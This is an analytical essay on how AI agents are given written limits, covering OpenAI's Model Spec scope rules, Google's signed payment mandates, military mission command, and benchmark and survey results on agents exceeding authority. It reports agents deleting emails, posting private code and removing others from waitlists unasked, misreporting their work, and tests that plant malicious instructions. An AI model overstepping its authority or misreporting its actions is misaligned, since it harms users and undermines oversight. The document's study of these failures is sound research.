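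## Written limits for AI agents and whether they are kept

Companies that build AI agents have started to write down how much discretion the agents may take. OpenAI's rules, which are among the most detailed, are part of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company added the rules in September 2025, after it released an agent that could take actions as well as answer questions. The notes compare the agent to a consultant who has agreed a scope of work with a client.

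### A scope agreed in advance

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) accepts that an agent can't ask the user to confirm every step of a complicated job. It therefore requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money, sending emails or deleting files), and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. A product's design can set this scope, as when a programmer turns on a setting that lets a coding agent change files directly. Otherwise the agent can propose a scope.

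In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the agent to "go ahead and book everything". Before booking anything, the agent lists what it takes the job to be, including non-stop flights if possible, three nights near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks the user to correct the list. The agent has suggested limits for an open instruction, including a budget the user never mentioned.

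An agent that followed this example would not go straight from "research this and decide" to a payment. OpenAI suggests storing the scope as a record with fixed fields, so software can check the agent's actions against it. The donor's record might look like this.

| Field | What the donor's record might contain |
|---|---|
| Allowed tools | Web search, the charity register, one bank transfer |
| Maximum cost | £5,000, including fees |
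| Latest time | 6 p.m. today |
| Limits on particular tools | The transfer may go only to a registered charity |
| Additional details | "Small charities near me if possible. Ask before sending money abroad." |

A payment system can enforce the first four fields without anyone deciding what counts as good giving. The donor describes what she cares about in the last field, in ordinary words that the agent has to interpret. Unlike an investment mandate, OpenAI's suggested record has no separate section for the objective, although the donor could write her purpose under additional details.

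Every scope must also have a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. An agent that kept delaying the donor's gift to let the £5,000 grow would therefore need her agreement to keep waiting.

OpenAI allows no exceptions to the agreed scope, even if an action outside it "seems to be in the user's best interest". An agent that thinks a broader scope would give much better results has to tell the user and ask. This can leave the user worse off. Suppose a traveller lets an agent spend up to £150 on a hotel, and the last room in town costs £155 while he is on a plane and can't be reached. The agent can't book it, though he would almost certainly have paid the extra £5.

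The rule is still a sensible default. If the agent could go over the limit whenever it judged that he wouldn't mind, the £150 would become just one more fact for it to weigh, and he would have to trust its judgement in the cases where he had chosen not to. He can keep the rule and still get the room by writing "up to £170 if you can't reach me". How much the rule inconveniences him depends mostly on how long he takes to answer a message, and for most purchases the wait does little harm.

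Scopes can also be too narrow. OpenAI warns that a user who has to confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything out of habit, and she would then not really be using her right to decide.

Web pages can also contain instructions that would widen an agent's scope. Under the Model Spec, text that an agent reads through its tools normally has no authority over it, so a line on a charity's site telling agents to double their gifts doesn't change the donor's instructions. According to the release notes, an October 2025 clarification lets a model give some of this text implicit authority when doing so fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A payment page's request for a reference number would probably qualify.

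### Goals the instruction doesn't contain

Another section of the October 2025 Model Spec lets the agent pursue only goals "entailed by applicable instructions". The agent may not seek revenue for OpenAI or its own survival, accumulate data, credentials or other resources, or act as an enforcer of law or morality. It can consider such things only where they are strictly instrumental to following instructions. The rule covers even OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. A model may consider that goal when it interprets the Model Spec, but it should never act directly on it unless explicitly told to.

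Read strictly, the rule would make "do some good with it" impossible to carry out. An agent that settles on eye clinics adopts the goal of restoring sight, which nobody's instruction entails. On Richardson's account of specification, restoring sight entails doing good, since it is one way of doing good. Restoring sight isn't merely instrumental either, because it would be the good that the gift does.

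OpenAI is unlikely to mean this, since it also expects agents to fill in missing details and pursue agreed sub-goals. The rules are consistent if the user agrees to the specification. If the agent proposes eye clinics and the user accepts, restoring sight becomes part of her instruction. The donor reached the night nurses through the same kind of conversation, but this one ends with a written record.

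If she can't be reached, the agent needs a default. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have the goals of "an average, reasonable human being", with a weak preference for things like kindness, truth and human flourishing. The researchers gave the shopping agents in the experiments much the same instruction, to buy for a typical person. If the agent is still unsure, OpenAI wants it to make assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios.

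That advice would probably exclude the charity that makes patients attend a religious service, because many people would object to it. It may also exclude the hospice, if the donor might care most about lives saved. The agent might end up choosing a large children's charity that few people object to but that she would never have chosen. This caution is reasonable with a stranger's money, but it also means that the less an agent knows about its principals, the more alike their gifts will be.

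Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives more weight to a user's wider goals. Anthropic asks Claude to consider the request itself, the deeper aim behind it, and standards the user hasn't mentioned, such as keeping to the programming language she already uses. Anthropic also warns against reading people too literally or too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument changed.

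Anthropic and OpenAI are closer than this suggests on what a model may do unasked. Anthropic's example of a deeper aim is a user who asks Claude to fix one bug and presumably wants the whole program to work. Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. OpenAI's example is a user having trouble with a colleague. The model can suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. Both companies let the model interpret the user's goals broadly when it gives information and more narrowly when it acts. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, the agent may offer over-help but waits to be asked before giving it.

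This works well for closed instructions. A donor who asked for the cheapest transfer can hear about Gift Aid and decide for herself whether to claim it. But when she tells the agent to "decide", its broad reading of her goals has to guide its actions as well as the information it gives her.

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It is now based on five values, the most basic of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI means that a model should understand what people want and value, and use judgement when its understanding is incomplete. In one of the document's examples, a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows that it is assuming them and lets the person correct it. For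 the donor, this would mean a line in the agent's message such as "I've assumed you still prefer causes near home", which is useful to her if it arrives before the payment.

OpenAI also changed the rule on side effects from a root-level rule, which neither developers nor users can override, to a default that a user can explicitly set aside. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regrets the change but finds the order of authority among instructions otherwise much the same. The change may matter little in practice, since users could already accept a side effect by agreeing to a scope that included it. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of the Model Spec.

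### Signed permission to pay

A written scope binds the agent, but a shop or bank handling the payment can't see what the user agreed to. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 partly to deal with this. The protocol is a shared technical standard that attaches the user's permission to the purchase as a digitally signed record called a mandate. If the user is present, she approves and signs for a particular basket of goods. If she won't be there, she signs an *intent mandate* beforehand, which can set conditions such as a price limit and a time window, and the agent may buy once the conditions are met. Google's example is an agent that buys concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

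In the specification Google published at the launch, an intent mandate describes in ordinary language what the user wants. The shopping agent writes this description, and the user confirms it before signing. The mandate can also list permitted merchants and products, require that the purchase be refundable, and set an expiry date.

The signature is good evidence that she agreed to these words, but it can't show that a purchase fits them. If the description says "red basketball shoes" and a maroon pair arrives, she and the shop still have to argue about what a reasonable person would call red. A mandate for a gift leaves even more open. One that reads "up to £5,000 to a registered charity by Friday" covers the eye clinics, the hospice and every other charity on the register. The bank can use it to refuse a payment of £6,000, or one to a political campaign, but not to check whether the agent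 chose thoughtfully or took the first search result.

OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent find a sweater or a hotel but leaves the payment to the user. She reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorizes the payment with her face or fingerprint. This stops the agent from spending money without her approval. It does much less to check how the agent chose the sweater, because the screen doesn't show the options the agent left out.

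### Purpose without method

Armies have long had to give instructions to people who will be out of reach when things go wrong. In the nineteenth century, the Prussian army developed an approach that many armies have since adopted, and the United States Army calls its version mission command. A commander states the operation's purpose and the intended result, sets limits, and leaves the method to the subordinate.

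Suppose a lieutenant tells a sergeant to hold a bridge until dawn so that ambulances can cross, and not to go beyond the river. At midnight the bridge collapses and the radio is dead. The order to hold the bridge is now useless, but the sergeant knows it was for the ambulances, so he finds a ford half a mile upstream and holds that. If he had been told only to hold the bridge, he would not have known to look for another crossing.

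The case is harder if he can hold the ford only from the far bank. Army doctrine allows a subordinate to depart from an order that no longer fits the situation if doing so serves the commander's intent, and expects him to report it as soon as he can. Under OpenAI's rule, an agent in the same position would have to stop before crossing the river and ask.

The difference is defensible. The sergeant can't ask, and people could die if he waits until morning. He has trained with his lieutenant's unit, he understands without being told what the army would never accept, and he will answer for his decision to a superior and perhaps to a court. The donor's agent can send her a message, and almost nothing is lost if the £5,000 sits in her account overnight. An agent that manages a factory's cooling system at three in the morning is more like the sergeant, and whoever sets its limits should say beforehand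 what it may do if nobody answers.

The other half of the practice transfers easily to AI agents. The sergeant uses the purpose to choose a ford on his own side of the river, which breaks no limit. Likewise, the donor's agent can use her written purpose to choose among the charities it is allowed to pay, but that purpose doesn't permit it to pay anyone else.

### Exceeding a limit and choosing badly

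An agent can upset its principal by exceeding its authority or by using it poorly, and it can do either without the other. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. Emily checks and finds that the deleted emails were only promotions. The agent judged well which emails she could do without, but she had not authorized it to delete them. The payment to the eye clinics is the opposite case, because the donor authorized it but may still think it was a poor choice.

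Permission settings can hide whether an agent did its job badly or exceeded its authority. Suppose a man is selling a sofa for £300, and his agent asks whether it may send a buyer the measurements. Tired of such questions, he clicks "always allow". The next day the agent accepts an offer of £120. If he had told it to sell the sofa, accepting offers was part of its job, but it did the job badly, assuming other buyers would have paid more. If he had only told it to answer buyers' questions, it had no authority to accept any offer, and he could complain even if it had got the full £300.

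The setting is the same in both versions. It controls whether the agent must ask before using the messaging tool, which can be used both to send measurements and to sell a sofa. Choosing "Always allow" therefore removed a check without defining what the agent was supposed to do. A better setting would distinguish messages that commit him to something from messages that don't.

Some limits don't come from the principal. Suppose a woman tells her agent to get her into a full gym class, and the agent finds that the booking system lets it remove the person ahead of her on the waitlist, and does so. She might truthfully say that she never meant that, but the agent would have had no authority even if she had. On Hobbes's account, an agent's authority is a right that the principal has and lends out. She has no right to take other people off the list, so no instruction of hers, however open, could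 have authorized it. OpenAI's rule on side effects partly covers such cases, since it calls for methods that cause little disruption to people who aren't users.

The remedies differ too. If an agent exceeds its authority, its principal can take away a tool, lower a spending limit or require approval. If it chooses badly within its authority, she will gain more by explaining more fully what she wants. People who respond to every disappointment with a tighter limit will end up with an agent that can do little harm but also little useful work.

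### How often agents exceed their authority

OpenAI checks compliance with the Model Spec by sampling a model's response to a conversation and having another model score it from 1 to 7 against the document and a set of criteria. OpenAI takes the median of five such scores. This method suits rules about what a model writes in reply. Whether an agent stays within its scope depends on what it does over many steps, so researchers have to observe it as it works.

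Zhang and colleagues did this with a test called AuthorizationBench. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorized, drawn from online forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research. For each case they wrote an "authorization contract" containing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and one or more specific actions that would be out of bounds. In one case, the user asks an agent to work out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but on the way it posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

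Varying these cases gave 286 tasks in ten areas of life and work. Two people independently reviewed 35 of them; one judged 94.3% to be well designed and the other 100%. Each task puts pressure on the agent to break the limit. This is usually ordinary pressure from the instructions or the working environment, but sometimes it is a malicious message telling the agent to do the forbidden thing. The agent can always finish the task without breaking the limit, but the researchers didn't block the forbidden action, so it can always do that too. If the agent asks, a simulated user approves proposals within the scope and refuses those outside it, but doesn't volunteer where the boundary is.

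They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, or about 1,300 of them.

| Comparison | Share of runs in which the agent exceeded its authority |
|---|---|
| Best and worst configuration | 10.5% and 26.6% |
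| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Breach causes direct harm, or doesn't | 17.9% and 20.8% |
| Ordinary pressure, or a malicious message | 23.5% and 17.6% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or didn't | 14.0% and 21.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results and GLM 5.3 the worst. Both ran in the same harness with high reasoning effort, so the choice of model probably accounts for most of the gap. More reasoning made almost no difference on average, though it helped some models and hurt others. Thinking longer helps an agent find ways to finish the task, but some of those ways will break its limits.

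Agents also did worse under ordinary pressure than when a malicious message told them to misbehave. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to respect the limits of what someone has authorized. An agent that has learned to distrust suspicious messages may still tidy an inbox that its user only wanted it to look at.

Agents that consulted the user had a lower rate, but asking may not be the cause. Some tasks may have more obvious limits, making agents more likely both to ask and to comply. The models that ask more often may also be more careful, and would have done better even without asking. But asking could well help, since the simulated user refuses any forbidden action that an agent proposes. If every run falls into one of the two groups, the overall rate of 19.2% implies that agents consulted the user in a little under a third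 of runs. They still exceeded their authority in 14% of the runs where they consulted the user.

Agents likely exceed their authority in fewer than one in five everyday tasks, because the test tasks came from cases in which agents had already gone wrong, and all of them put the agent under some pressure. The measured rate could also be too low for the test tasks, because it counts only the actions listed in each contract and would miss an agent that overstepped in a way nobody had thought of.

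### Whether agents ask first

Under OpenAI's rules, an agent that is unsure of its scope should ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models do. It has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In 48 matched pairs, the two scenarios differ in one feature. In one pair, a user tells the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action either moves a thumbnail to the Trash or deletes it permanently.

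Pochampally compared ten models with the majority view of three computer science students. Agreement turned out to be a poor measure. A crude rule that looked for certain risky words and phrases agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so it was mostly ignoring the features that ought to matter. The models' decisions moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of pairs. (Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, in order to show that a high score can mean little.)

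Some models' decisions to act depended heavily on how the question was presented. Pochampally gave models the same 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, such as a menu of options, the same menu in a different order, or an open question. How often Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act varied by at most 4.2 percentage points across formats, while the small open model GPT-OSS-20B varied by up to 52.5 points. A user of such a model can't know whether it checked with her because of the stakes or because of how the app's developer phrased the options.

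Every model also checked with the user less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of this gap may come from the test. A menu that includes "ask for permission" reminds the model that it can ask, while a model working with tools has to think of asking unprompted. The model working with tools may also choose a milder action than the one it would have had to judge. But real agents work without the menu, so the lower figures are the better guide to what they will do. A donor therefore learns little by asking her agent whether it would check before sending money abroad.

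The models reacted most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. In one pair of scenarios, the agent can move a meeting. In one version the user has asked it to, and in the other the user has only asked it to report clashes in the next day's calendar. When the user had not requested the action, every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points. The students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in 8 of the 12 scenarios where nobody had requested the action, most students still voted to act.

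OpenAI's rule is in line with the models here. The students may have thought like Falcone and Castelfranchi, who expect people to welcome a helper that shows initiative. There were only three students, and they often disagreed, but their votes suggest that an agent that always follows instructions literally will sometimes annoy the person it is protecting.

GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking depended heavily on what the test measured. It had the lowest rate of exceeding its authority in AuthorizationBench, with one harness and high reasoning effort. In DelegationBench, at medium effort, it chose to act in 54.8% of the scenarios where most of the students would have stopped, the third-highest rate of the ten models. It may seldom ask before acting and still mostly stay within bounds, which would suit a busy principal well unless it misjudged a boundary.

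Pochampally also tested three models on cases in which a written policy settled the right answer. Some of the cases included working tools. The models got between 97.3% and 100% right, after adjusting for how common each answer was. This is the best evidence here that written limits work. The same kinds of models wavered when they had to infer a limit but followed a stated one almost perfectly. For the donor, "ask me before you send money abroad" is likely to work far better than hoping her agent will realize it should ask. But the policies were short and clear, and the tests didn't cover whether an agent in the middle of a long job still follows a rule it read hours before.

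### Failures as users report them

Neither test shows which breaches bother people in practice. Mittal and colleagues looked for these in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They kept complaints about how an agent had behaved and left out those about it not being capable enough. From these complaints, they listed 23 kinds of failure, including overstepping authority, misreporting what the agent had done, and using up time and money without making progress. One user, whose words they paraphrase, supervised the agent so closely that the work took "several times longer than just doing it myself".

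About 2.7% of the posts (4,367) described such a failure. This share does not show how often agents fail, because people post about many other things and are more likely to write about a disaster than about work that went well. The software that sorted the posts also missed roughly a third of the failures that human readers found.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed users and found that one of the most common failures was an agent running on without making progress, which researchers have hardly studied. The rarest was an agent exposing sensitive information, which has an established field of research. Written limits should help with the common failure, since a maximum cost and a shutdown timer stop an agent that isn't making progress, whatever the reason. They don't help if the agent misreports what it did. The principal can't use the agent's own account to check whether it kept a limit, so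 she needs a log kept by the software around the agent.

Users also seem to care whether an agent stays within its authority, even when the results are good. Mittal and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pochampally and others in which people often regretted delegating when an agent overstepped, even though they rated the finished work a success. Emily had the same complaint about her inbox. Similarly, the museum visitors liked the robot's own tour but were less happy with how it had chosen for them.

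### Testing open instructions

These tests measure whether an agent stays within the stated limits of an instruction, so they cannot give a result without those limits. To add "research this and decide" to AuthorizationBench, somebody would have to write a contract for it. The contract would forbid actions such as spending more than £5,000, paying a political campaign and keeping the money invested, and it would require a gift to a charity after some research. An agent could get a perfect score while ignoring the donor, because it would pass whether it paid the eye clinics, the hospice or the same malaria charity for every donor.

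DelegationBench does not address this point either, because it tests whether a model should take a proposed action, not which action it should propose. An agent that paid the eye clinics at once would get a different mark from one that first asked whether to pay them, even though both chose the same charity.

Its matched pairs could still be useful. Researchers could vary the facts about the donor under an open instruction, much as the shopping experiments varied the page. They would only have to decide which way each fact should move the choice, not which charity is best for her. This is easy for her promise to her nephew, because the £200 she promised him should come out of the gift. It is harder for a note that her father wanted to die at home. That might point to the hospice, to nurses who visit people at home, or to a campaign for better home care, which her instruction doesn't allow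 the agent to fund.
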